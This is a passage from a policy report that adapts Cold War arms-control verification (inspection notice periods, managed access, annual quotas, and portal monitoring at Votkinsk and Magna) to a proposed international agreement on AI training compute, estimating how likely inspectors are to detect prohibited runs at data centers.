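One of these activities is wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. Laboratories can then identify the uranium isotopes in individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. A few particles enriched well above the declared level would show that something was wrong, even if the plant had returned to normal production before the inspectors arrived.

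Computing leaves no comparable dust. The nearest equivalent would be the records inside the chips that Shavit proposed.

### How quickly a job can stop

Scheduling software can cancel a training job in seconds. Before cancelling, the host could save the 14 terabytes of training state for a model with one trillion parameters in less than two and a half minutes, using a storage system that writes 100 gigabytes per second. Two hours' notice is about 50 times as long as the save would take.

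Under the INF timetable, the host state could have 30 hours between the first notice and the start of the inspection, and inspectors could then stay for up to 24 hours. If the host suspended a run for all 54 hours, the run would finish a little over two days late. With 12 random visits a year, about one visit on average would fall during a 29-day run. The estimate that 12 visits give a 63% chance of catching a 30-day run therefore applies only if the host gets almost no notice or the run leaves evidence behind.

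Visiting inspectors will rarely see a prohibited run in progress unless the host makes a mistake. Cutting notice from 24 hours to two doesn't change this, but it makes a large difference to physical evidence, because hardware takes much longer to move than software. If a crew could remove one rack every ten minutes from a site with 1,400, it would clear about 1,000 in a week, but only 60 in ten hours and 12 in two. Short notice therefore makes a chip count much more reliable, and it leaves less time to alter records the operator hasn't yet committed.

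An agreement could also copy the INF Treaty's ban on movements. Once the inspectorate had named a site, the host couldn't remove chips or storage drives until the team arrived. It could require the host to leave every computing job running too, but inspectors who were still on their way would need instruments that record between visits to tell whether the host had complied.

Inspectors might still notice a stopped run if they have reliable records of electricity use. They could compare the hours after each notice with the same hours on ordinary days. A single dip could have an innocent cause, such as maintenance or low customer demand, but a sharp change after every notice would be harder to explain.

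### What the host can reasonably ask for

Even a host that intends to comply has reasons to want notice. Data centers contain high-voltage equipment, noisy cooling systems and machinery that a visitor could damage by accident. Under the INF protocol, inspectors had to follow the site's safety rules and avoid delaying its work unnecessarily, and the host had to supply protective clothing. The protocol also limited briefings and safety procedures to an hour, so the host couldn't use them to keep inspectors outside indefinitely. A similar limit would make sense for data centers.

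The host also needs people to meet the inspectors. Liang (2010) quotes the terms of a planned contract for missile-defence work at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The terms anticipated New START inspections and required the contractor, once a visit was due, to have staff available 24 hours a day to open one storage bunker and escort the inspectors, although the treaty would allow only one such visit a year. If inspections can happen at any time, someone with the authority to open every hall always has to be on call. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

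For the INF Treaty, the United States needed escorts as well as inspectors, and Harahan reports early estimates of up to 400 people for the two jobs. Escort teams had to be ready to meet Soviet inspectors at seven entry points in the United States and Western Europe. In a reciprocal AI agreement, each government would similarly have to accept whatever notice period it demanded of the other.

Customers' data is harder to protect than the equipment. A cloud company may run jobs for banks, hospitals and rival AI developers in the same building, and none of them agreed to let a foreign government look at their files. The operator could move some customers' work elsewhere with two days' notice but probably not with two hours', so the parties have to agree in advance on what inspectors may see.

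Managed access is a set of agreed limits on what inspectors see and do at a sensitive site. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for such limits to protect commercial secrets, keep the site safe and secure, or stop the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. The limits must not stop the IAEA from obtaining credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

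The INF protocol shows how precise these limits can be. Inspectors could look inside buildings and containers large enough to hold a prohibited item, but they could examine smaller ones only from the outside. In some inspections, the host had to show that a large covered object wasn't a prohibited missile or launcher, for instance by weighing it or removing part of the cover. When inspectors wanted a photograph, the host's escorts took it with the inspectors' camera, and each side kept a print. Any question the two sides couldn't settle went into the inspection report.

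Some of these measures would work well in data centers. An operator could cover screens and labels, take the photographs itself, and show that a closed cabinet contained only cooling equipment. The size rule would protect much less, because AI chips fit almost anywhere. Inspectors looking for hidden chips would have to enter nearly every room, so the limits would have to apply mainly to what they could read inside. For instance, they might check a chip's serial number and compare a job log with its hash without opening any customer's files.

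## Annual inspection quotas

A host can use notice periods and managed access to limit what inspectors learn, and it can also cap how often they visit. The best-known dispute over such a cap was between the United States and the Soviet Union, in the nuclear test ban talks that ended in 1963.

### Three or seven: the test-ban talks

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and instruments around 1960 couldn't always distinguish the two. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unidentified tremors each year. According to TIME's *world test ban chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in August 1960, and the Soviet Union proposed three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

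The American number came from a formula of one inspection for every five unidentified events, according to *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such events a year on their territory, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists counted more, and the formula capped inspections at 20, for 100 events. By late 1962 Dean, who led the US delegation at the disarmament conference in Geneva, was asking for eight to ten, partly because of progress in seismic research. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, rejected any link between the number of tremors and the number of inspections. He offered two or three "invitational" inspections, and Dean couldn't tell whether inspectors would have a right to go or would have to wait for an invitation.

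The two governments then misunderstood each other. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed Dean had said that two to four inspections might be enough. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, and offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on the way to a site. Khrushchev answered that he considered inspection unnecessary and had agreed to two or three only to get a treaty. Officials met ten times in January 1963 before the Soviet side ended the talks (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*).

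Official American policy early that year was to ask for ten inspections, but the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* shows that William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, thought six would be acceptable. In February the United States lowered its demand to seven. It included this number in a joint memorandum with Britain on 1 April, according to an official history at the LBJ Library (2025). The Soviet Union stayed at three. On 15 July Khrushchev told the Western negotiators that he would permit no inspections, according to another Office of the Historian note. The Western negotiators then settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without inspections.

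### What seven inspections could have found

Daley argues that neither number came from a technical expert and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. A memorandum from inside the US military supports him. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had identified four probabilities that determine whether inspections expose a secret test:

1. Instruments detect the event.
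2. Inspectors choose it from among the other unidentified events.
3. The area they search includes the test site.
4. They find the evidence once they are in the right place.

The chance of exposing a test is the product of four probabilities. Suppose instruments detect 90% of tests, inspectors investigate six of 60 tremors chosen at random, their search area includes the test site 70% of the time, and when it does, they find proof half the time. The chance is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 3%.

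Smith did this calculation in *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, using estimates from a Defense Department paper. Five inspections a year gave one chance in 100 under fairly conservative assumptions, and six gave three in 100 under fairly liberal ones. He doubted that either figure would convince the American public. He also objected to the usual reply that secret underground tests couldn't change the military balance, because inspections would then be unnecessary and the Soviet Union would be right to call them political.

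Smith's figures probably understate what seven inspections would have achieved. He starts from tremors selected at random, whereas real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious ones. A government that needed a series of tests would also have risked detection several times. But the difference between three and seven inspections matters little if each one adds less than one percentage point to the chance of detection. Better instruments or more thorough searches might have done more for American security than four extra visits.

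### How later treaties set the number

A quota also entitles inspectors to visit up to the agreed number of times without giving a reason, and a host that turns them away within that limit breaks the treaty. Khrushchev's invitations would not have given inspectors this right.

Later treaties began with few inspections. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, Harahan writes, 35 countries could send four-person teams to observe large military exercises. Hosts could not refuse, but a country could make only one inspection a year in each country outside its own alliance. The signatories made five inspections in total in 1987.

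The INF Treaty, signed that December, allowed far more. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five, in addition to visits to check the initial declarations and the destruction of missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The inspecting side chose from the sites listed in the treaty. The quota could fall because the treaty required both countries to destroy all the missiles it covered within three years. The treaty also confined missiles to the listed sites, except while they were in transit, so finding one anywhere else proved a violation (Reagan Library, 1987). An AI agreement could apply the same rule to chips. It would have less reason to lower the quota over time, because the chips would stay in use and better algorithms would shorten prohibited runs.

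START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed 28 inspections a year. Ten of them were for checking how many warheads a missile carried, and no more than two of these could take place at any one base, according to an official analysis republished by the Federation of American Scientists. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the inspecting side named the site only after its team had landed.

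New START reduced the total to 18. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The other eight were Type Two inspections, which covered weapons that weren't deployed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers the 18 equivalent to the earlier 28, because one Type One inspection could verify data that had taken two visits under START I. Negotiators who argue only about the number of visits can therefore overlook how much each visit covers, since one with wider access may replace two narrower ones.

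The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limits tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. It bases each state's inspection quota on its number of "objects of verification", which are mainly military units that hold the limited weapons. Separate storage sites also count, as do training establishments with more than 12 weapons in any one category, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*. In the treaty's long-term phase, a state must accept inspections each year equal to 15% of its objects, so a state with 60 objects must accept nine. The share was 20% in the first 120 days, when inspectors were checking the initial declarations. A decision analysis from the time of the negotiations, catalogued as *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation* (2008), describes the size of this first quota as an important unresolved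 issue.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons chooses which plants to inspect, partly at random. For ordinary industrial plants, the convention limits routine inspections to two a year at each site. For lower-risk plants, it also limits the yearly total in each country to three inspections plus 5% of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 60 such sites accepts at most six inspections a year. For a country with 400, the formula gives 23, so the limit of 20 applies.

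| Treaty | Routine visits a host must accept each year | Limit on concentrating them |
|---|---|---|
| INF | 20, later 15, then 10 | At most half in any one country where the other side had based missiles |
| START I | 28 | At most two warhead inspections at one base |
| New START | 18 | At most ten at operational bases |
| CFE | 15% of objects | At most half by the same inspecting state |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, lower-risk plants | 3 + 5% of sites, up to 20 | At most two at one plant |

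All five set the number year by year and have no general rule for saving visits, so an unused visit lapses.

### Converting a quota into a detection probability

Suppose a host has 60 declared data centers and accepts 18 visits a year. Inspectors pick the sites and dates at random and don't go to any site twice in a year, so each site has a 30% chance of a visit. If a 30-day prohibited run leaves no trace, inspectors have to come during those 30 days. The probability is

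18/60 × 30/365 ≈ 2.5%.

If records of the run last a year, a visit at any time in that year can reveal it, and the probability is 30%.

| Visits per year to 60 sites | 30-day run, no lasting evidence | Records last a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 18 | 2.5% | 30% |
| 30 | 4.1% | 50% |
| 60 | 8.2% | 100% |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a run.

In the earlier deterrence example, the chance of detection had to exceed 25%. Inspectors can achieve this with 16 visits across the 60 sites if records last a year, but without such records they need about 210 visits, far more than any treaty in the table allows. Negotiators would therefore gain more from making the host's records reliable than from doubling the quota.

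Lasting records also make it riskier for the host to split a run between sites. If the host uses four of its 60 data centers and the records at any one of them would reveal the run, 18 visits have a 77% chance of revealing it. Without lasting records, the chance is about 9%.

Inspectors can improve the odds by visiting the sites where a run is most likely. If only 12 of the 60 sites have enough chips for a 30-day run, using all 18 visits on those 12 raises the chance of catching a run that leaves no trace to about 12%. This requires the right to visit a site more than once a year. If the agreement forbids repeat visits, only 12 of the 18 visits can go to large sites, and the chance is about 8%. Even if repeat visits are allowed, inspectors still need to visit the other 48 sites occasionally, because the host could otherwise combine several of them for a run without any risk.

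### When the visits run out

The host escorts every inspection, so it always knows how many are left. If inspectors make their 18th and last visit of the year on 30 September, the host has 92 days before the next quota begins, enough for three consecutive 30-day runs. A limit on visits to each site creates the same problem on a smaller scale. If a data center can receive only one visit a year and inspectors come in February, the host knows they can't return to that site until January.

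Inspectors can avoid running out of visits by keeping one in reserve, as they do in Dresher's inspection game, but the reserve takes up much of a small quota. One visit is about 6% of a quota of 18 but a third of a quota of three. Dean told Kuznetsov that with only two or three inspections a year "there would really only be one", because the United States could never let itself run out and, after using one, would always debate whether it could risk another.

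One remedy is a quota that covers several years. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, suggested this to Khrushchev in a joint letter of April 1963, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They credited the idea to neutral countries at the Geneva talks. The letter gave no figure, but a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the quota at about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

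*Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* proposed a more detailed version, with 15 inspections over five years for the whole Soviet Union, which matched Khrushchev's three a year, and another ten for the Kurile Islands alone. About 38% of Soviet earthquakes happened on these remote islands, which had no important military installations. The Soviets had objected that the West could use all its inspections in one year and then abandon the treaty, so Wiesner added yearly ceilings of four for the first quota and three for the second.

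Carrying unused visits over removes the safe weeks at the end of most years, but not at the end of the whole period. If inspectors used four of Wiesner's 15 visits every year, they would have three left for the fourth year and none for the fifth. A rolling limit, such as 18 visits in any 365 days, doesn't reset on a single date, but it still creates a safe period after a burst of visits.

A daily draw leaves no period when the host can be sure inspectors won't come, but it doesn't limit the number of visits. A treaty can add an annual ceiling. If the draw averages 18 visits a year and the ceiling is 25, inspectors would reach the ceiling in only about 6% of years, so the host would seldom know that it faced no more visits that year.

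Wiesner's regional quota suggests another bargain, in which a host might accept many visits to commercial data centers if it had to accept only a few at sites that also do military work. The host could then put a prohibited run at the sites inspectors seldom visit. Kennedy raised a similar objection when Khrushchev implied that inspections should take place only in earthquake zones. He pointed out that a tremor elsewhere would be especially suspicious.

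### Extra visits and challenge inspections

An agreement can also grant extra visits when something unusual happens. Under START I, after mobile missile launchers returned to their bases from an exercise, the other side could pick up to 40% of the bases involved at random and inspect them to check that all the launchers were accounted for. Dean's formula would similarly have added one inspection for every five unidentified tremors above 60, up to the limit of 20 inspections.

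At a data center, a broken seal, a gap in a sealed instrument's record or a chip missing from the count might trigger an extra visit. These visits wouldn't count towards the quota, so the host could still be inspected after the last routine visit. The treaty should name triggers that both sides can confirm. If "suspicious activity" were enough, an inspectorate could claim it whenever it wanted another look at a rival's equipment.

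Inspectors also need a way to reach places that the host hasn't declared. In a challenge inspection, one state demands to visit a place where it suspects another of a violation. According to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, the CFE Treaty gives challenge inspections a separate, smaller quota, so states don't have to use up routine visits on them. The host may refuse, but it then has to provide reasonable assurance by other means that the area contains none of the weapons the treaty limits.

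The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no annual limit on challenge inspections, which any member can request anywhere on another member's territory. The host can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A request is a public accusation, and the government making it loses credibility if it turns out to be wrong. Even if it is right, it may have to reveal how it came to suspect the site.

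An international inspectorate might make such accusations less personal. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. Institutional bodies ran only 21% of all the mechanisms, but nine of the 13 that dealt with challenges. Thirteen cases are too few to show that institutions handle challenges better, and agreements among many countries may simply be more likely to have both institutions and challenge mechanisms. In two-party agreements, 58 of 61 mechanisms relied on the parties inspecting each other, so a US-Chinese agreement that had an outside body handle challenges would be unusual.

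Challenge inspections are a poor substitute for routine visits. An agreement could make them easier to use by giving each side two or three a year that need no justification. Inspectors could then visit an undeclared building without formally accusing anyone.

### Equal quotas for unequal parties

Two rivals will probably find it easiest to agree on the same number of visits each, because neither has to explain to its public why it accepted more inspections than the other. But if one side has more sites, the same quota covers a smaller share of them. Under the INF Treaty, American teams could inspect 130 Soviet sites, while Soviet teams could inspect 31 American ones. After the initial inspections of all the sites, 20 visits a year were enough to cover 15% of the Soviet sites and 65% of the American ones, if inspectors visited no site twice.

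Suppose one party to an AI agreement declares 100 data centers and the other 30. With 18 visits each, inspectors could see 18% of the first party's sites and 60% of the second's. To cover 30% of both, they would need 30 visits to the first party and nine to the second. The party with more data centers may object to accepting over three times as many visits, but it has more places to hide a run.

The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other, requires large countries to accept more flights than small ones. The text published by the Government of Canada defines a passive quota as the number of flights a state has to accept. The CFE Treaty's percentage has a similar effect. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention's ceiling of 20 inspections a year limits inspections to a smaller share of plants in countries that have many. A country with 400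 lower-risk plants can have no more than 5% of them inspected each year, compared with 10% for a country with 60.

Any formula based on the number of sites also encourages hosts to divide or count their sites to their advantage. A host with a fixed quota could spread its chips across many small data centers, so that each visit covers fewer of them. If the quota is a percentage of sites, the host could declare a campus of eight buildings as one site and accept fewer visits. The CFE Treaty avoids some of this problem by counting military units instead of bases, since one base may contain several units.

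Computing power would be a better basis for data center quotas. If hosts accepted one visit a year for every 100,000 H100-equivalents, a country with three million would accept 30 visits and one with 900,000 would accept nine. The Abilene site alone would add seven to the American total. The inspectorate could still decide where to use the visits, so a host would gain little by splitting or merging sites. But the host would have a reason to under-report its chips, so inspectors would have to check the count before using it to set the quota.

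### How New START's inspections ended

Inspectors can't use their annual quota if they can't travel. In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused New START inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The two countries extended the treaty on 3 February 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022), while inspections were still paused.

The two sides never agreed on how to restart inspections. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, complaining that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working on equal terms. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without another inspection.

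Each side lost about 100 visits in those six years. The two governments continued to exchange data on their forces until the suspension. But the inspections were meant to verify that data, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so for three years each side had the other's figures and could not check them on the ground.

An AI agreement could let inspectors make up visits missed during an emergency and set a date by which visits must resume. Refusing a visit after that date would count as a violation. The made-up visits would reveal an earlier run only if its records had survived the pause, so the agreement could also require hosts to keep all records until inspectors returned.

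## Permanent monitoring at the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

Inspectors who live beside a site don't have to fly in for each inspection, and the host has no unobserved months in which to break the rules. The United States and the Soviet Union first tried this under the INF Treaty. Besides its yearly quota of short-notice visits, each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one missile factory in the other country, day and night, for up to 13 years. The American inspectors were posted at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people near the Ural Mountains, and the Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah.

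### A banned missile and its permitted double

The treaty banned the SS-20, a nuclear missile that Soviet crews moved and launched on trucks. It didn't ban the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that also travelled by truck, and the Soviet Union planned to keep building it at Votkinsk, where it had assembled the SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's official history, describes their similarities. Their first stages looked similar, their canisters had much the same size and weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars. The SS-25 had three stages, one more than the SS-20. Inside the closed canister, the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

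If the plant had packed an SS-20 into an SS-25 canister, the shipment would have looked ordinary in satellite photographs. Inspectors on short-notice visits would have had trouble finding the missile later, because they could examine a permitted missile's canister only from the outside. The Americans therefore wanted to check each missile as it left the plant.

### The rules at the gate

The inspectors watched the plant's one main gate, called the portal, and never entered the plant. A road and a railway line ran through the gate. The plant could have at most two other exits, which sensors monitored. Aircraft could not land inside the fence except in an emergency. Inspectors could also patrol the perimeter, which was 4.7 km long according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

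The plant had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to be an SS-20, or the longest stage of one, before it reached the portal. Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the declaration determined what happened next.

| Vehicle leaving the plant | What the inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| Too small or too light to hold a banned missile or its longest stage | Weigh and measure it, then let it go |
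| Large and heavy enough, but declared to hold no missile | Look inside; the plant had to show that any large container held no banned missile |
| Declared to hold a missile | Weigh and measure the canister, X-ray it, and sometimes open it |

The X-ray machine, CargoScan, measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage as a cable pulled the railcar through a shielded building. Eight times a year, whenever they chose, the inspectors could also have a canister opened and look at the missile inside.

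These openings added random sampling to a permanent presence. The inspectors saw every railcar leave, so they had a complete list to choose from. Plant staff had packed and dispatched each canister before they knew whether the inspectors would open it, so they couldn't swap the contents afterward.

Sampling alone would have been a modest safeguard. If the plant shipped 60 missiles a year and the inspectors opened eight at random, they would have had a 13% chance of finding a single hidden SS-20. Their chance of finding at least one would have been 52% if five were hidden and 79% if ten were. As with any yearly quota, the inspectors could also use up their openings before the year ended. Scanning every missile removed both weaknesses, which is why the US government didn't consider its monitoring fully operational until CargoScan worked.

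Even then, the post covered only one factory. It could not show that nobody was assembling SS-20s somewhere else.

### Staff and costs

Colonel Douglas Englund led the first American team to Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. The inspectors initially stayed in a city hotel, and Soviet escorts took them 15 km by bus to the plant for each shift. Each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors. Keeping four people on duty around the clock takes about 17 full-time staff, so a limit of 30 people left enough for managers, interpreters, engineers and cooks, but not for a second site.

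Most of the team were civilians from Hughes, an American defence contractor. The Los Angeles Times' *25 Technicians ‘Willing to Sacrifice’ Will Go to the Soviet Union* reports that Hughes would receive $1.6 million for the first two months and up to $24.1 million if the contract ran for five years. The five-year total works out to about $4.8 million a year, or $190,000 for each of the 25 technicians, in the prices of the time. It excludes the five military staff and probably much of the equipment and transport. In January 1989 alone, the US Air Force flew ten cargo planes of furnishings and equipment to the nearest large city.

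By mid-1989 the Americans had moved into three dormitories in a compound about 50 yards from the main exit. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined them in 1991, described the work in a letter that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Everyone, whatever their speciality, spent several 12-hour shifts a week in a small metal building, watching traffic leave the plant. They lived on about 2.5 acres. To go anywhere else, they needed an escort and had to request permission a day ahead, which the Soviet side often refused.

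### The crisis of March 1990

CargoScan took far longer to set up than the rest of the post. The two governments did not sign a detailed memorandum on its installation and use until December 1989, and American technicians fitted the X-ray source the following month. For about 20 months after they arrived, the inspectors relied on outside measurements and the eight openings.

In February 1990 the Americans declared the X-ray machine ready. Soviet officials disagreed. They objected to how it stored data on magnetic tape and how the two sides would operate it together, and they questioned whether the X-rays were safe. Justin Lifflander, an inspector there, writes in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that these objections reflected fears about what a powerful X-ray might do to a missile full of solid fuel and what it might reveal about the design. The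 Soviets wanted a machine that photographed only as much of the missile as it needed to establish the dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). The American commander replied that the treaty and the new memorandum already authorised the scans.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to move the railcar into a building in the American compound, where they watched over it together for eight days while their governments argued. Lifflander remembers the Soviet guards laying their rifles on the floor and the two sides throwing an American football to pass the time. Plant officials said they faced $27,000 in fines for late delivery and asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would contribute.

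On 9 March the Soviets announced that the railcar was leaving. The American commander protested that the Soviets were denying his government a treaty right, and he used one of the openings. The inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, which indicated an SS-25. The railcar then left without a scan, and two more left after the inspectors examined them by hand.

James Baker, the US Secretary of State, complained to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. The dispute was more serious because news had just broken that East Germany secretly held 24 missiles of another type that the treaty banned. Experts from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could measure under the memorandum. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning railcars. The Americans recorded the episode as an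 "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

The right to open a canister limited the damage, since the inspectors could still check the disputed missile. It also helped that the evidence was a large object on rails, because the two sides could keep a railcar under joint guard for a week without losing anything they might want to examine later.

### The Soviet post in Utah

The Soviet Union had no equivalent problem, because the United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The Soviets wanted access to an American plant because the Americans had insisted on inspecting Votkinsk, as the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* explains. The two sides chose Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna for the Soviet monitoring post. The plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987.

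The Soviet team arrived on the same day the Americans reached Votkinsk but waited until 5 July to start work, out of respect for the American holiday. The plant covered 185 acres, and 400–500 vehicles entered and left each week. The inspectors observed everything that came out. They used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether large items exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. The memorandum of December 1989 reduced the length to 3.25 metres.

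The treaty required each government to pay for its own inspectors' housing, which the host built. The Soviets chose a site in a nearby town, where an apartment complex for 30 people with a swimming pool and tennis court cost $1.6 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Magna was useful to the Americans too. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often asked how their colleagues in Utah were treated, and the American commanders flew there to find out. Each government had people living under the other's rules, so a petty restriction at one post could lead to the same restriction at the other. Relations were often friendly. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports at least half a dozen marriages that began at Votkinsk, where the Soviet side had hired young women as interpreters. An inspectorate would have to weigh this goodwill against the risk that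 long-term residents become less willing to accuse their hosts.

### From searching for banned missiles to counting permitted ones

INF monitoring ended at both posts on 31 May 2001, when the treaty's 13 years of inspection rights ran out. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk because START I gave them a separate right to be there. They had begun monitoring under that treaty in January 1995, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*.

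The inspectors' task was different under START I, which allowed each side up to 1,100 warheads on mobile intercontinental missiles. They now had to count the SS-25s and their successors as they joined the Russian force. They measured each canister and recorded each missile's serial number, so inspectors who later found a missile at a base could check that it belonged there. START I didn't allow X-rays, presumably because the inspectors no longer had to prove that a missile wasn't an SS-20.

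The agency still sent up to 30 people in 2007, usually for three, six or 18 weeks at a time. A second American post, at Pavlograd in Ukraine, lasted only from January to May 1995. Russia could have opened one at Promontory, Utah, where the United States assembled the Peacekeeper missile, but lost that right in April 2001, a year after the Americans announced that production had stopped. From June 2001, Russia had no post in the United States, although Americans still monitored a Russian plant.

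The Americans left Votkinsk in early December 2009 as START I expired, and monitoring there did not resume under its successor, New START. PIR Center's *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (2021) says that the American negotiators at first wanted to keep the monitoring, but the Russians saw no value in it because it didn't verify any specific provision of the new treaty. American support had also weakened. The Bush administration had already left Votkinsk monitoring out of a proposal in November 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011).

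The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains why the post had become less important. New START had no separate limit on mobile missiles, and after 15 years of counting, the Americans had a good idea of how many Russia owned. Production had also fallen from dozens a year in the 1980s to six or seven, so the post had more than four monitors, out of a staff of 30, for each missile built in a year. In place of the post, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory, so that the United States could look for it by satellite. Inspectors could also check serial numbers at the bases.

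Critics thought the Americans gave up too much. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* ranks the loss of verification measures for mobile missiles among the most significant changes. Smith's *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020) lists the monitoring at Votkinsk among the precedents the new treaty could have built on. A host can leave a missile out of its notifications, but inspectors at the gate would see it leave. By contrast, Thielmann's *New START Verification* (2010) argues that START I guarded against forms of cheating that were implausible even during the Cold War and had since become even less plausible.

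Thielmann's case seems the stronger one for Russia in 2010, since a few hidden missiles would have made little difference to two countries that already had hundreds. It would be weaker for AI, because the number of chips is growing quickly, nobody has 15 years of reliable counts, and the parties may fear what a single prohibited run could produce.

### What a gate post could do at a data center

After a full count of a data center's chips, inspectors at the gate could keep the total up to date by recording every chip that arrived or left, without a new count at each visit. They would have to check traffic in both directions, whereas at Votkinsk only departures mattered. Extra chips brought in would shorten a prohibited run, and chips taken out could end up at a secret site.

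Searches would be harder at a data center than at a missile plant. The INF inspectors could ignore most vehicles because they were too small or too light to hold a missile, but a chip fits in a bag. If a data center had as much traffic as Magna, about 225 vehicles would leave each week. Searching each for 20 minutes would take nearly 11 hours a day, not counting checks on arriving vehicles or departing staff. Seals on the racks would reduce the work, because a thief would have to break one to take a chip.

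The START I post suggests that gate inspectors would be better placed at the factories that assemble AI servers. New chips leave these plants in bulk, as new missiles left Votkinsk. A plant that shipped a million chips a year in racks of 72 would send out about 38 racks a day. Inspectors could record the serial numbers and destinations, then check them at the data centers. These records would also help complete the registry that Shavit's sampling of chips depends on, although chips sold before the agreement would still be missing.

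A monitoring post at the gate cannot detect a training run, however, because the training data and the finished model can travel by cable. Sending out a two-terabyte model over 30 days takes about six megabits per second, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream, and would be easy to hide in a large site's ordinary traffic.

Monitoring the cable as closely as the gate would not solve the problem, because a model can be used without leaving the data center. To deploy an SS-20, the Soviet army had to move it out of the factory and past the American inspectors, but a host can run a model on the chips that trained it and send out only the results. Even if a copy of the model did leave, the training run would be over by the time it reached an exit.

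Resident inspectors could still use the sampling method from Votkinsk, with hashed job logs in place of sealed canisters. But to check the logs, they would need evidence from inside the building, which they couldn't get from a post at the gate.

An AI agreement that depends on new instruments could also face a delay like the one with CargoScan. The INF Treaty gave the Americans the right to use an imaging machine, but the two sides spent 20 months, until March 1990, settling how it would work. In that time, a host with 100,000 H100-class chips could complete about 20 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Negotiators could avoid this delay by testing the instruments together and agreeing on what data they record before the limits take effect. They would also need a fallback as good as opening the canister, such as a right to stop a disputed job and preserve its saved state under joint seal until experts from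 both sides had examined it.

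## Permanent monitoring inside nuclear plants: the HEU Purchase Agreement and Rokkasho

In February 1993, the United States and Russia signed an agreement under which Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from dismantled warheads to low-enriched uranium and sell it to the United States as fuel for power stations. But Russia's enrichment plants could also make low-enriched uranium from ordinary stocks. Inspectors at the gate could not have distinguished this fuel from fuel made from warheads, so Russia could have sold it and kept its weapons uranium. The United States therefore wanted to watch the dilution itself.

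Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) equates the 500 tonnes with about 20,000 warheads and describes how Russia processed the uranium. Plants at Seversk and Ozersk received weapon parts in sealed containers, cut them into shavings and burned the shavings to an oxide. Seversk and a third plant, at Zelenogorsk, converted the oxide into uranium hexafluoride gas. Seversk, Zelenogorsk and a fourth plant, at Novouralsk, then blended the gas with uranium enriched to 1.5%. Blending reduced the uranium-235 content from about 90% in the weapons uranium to at most 5% in the finished fuel.

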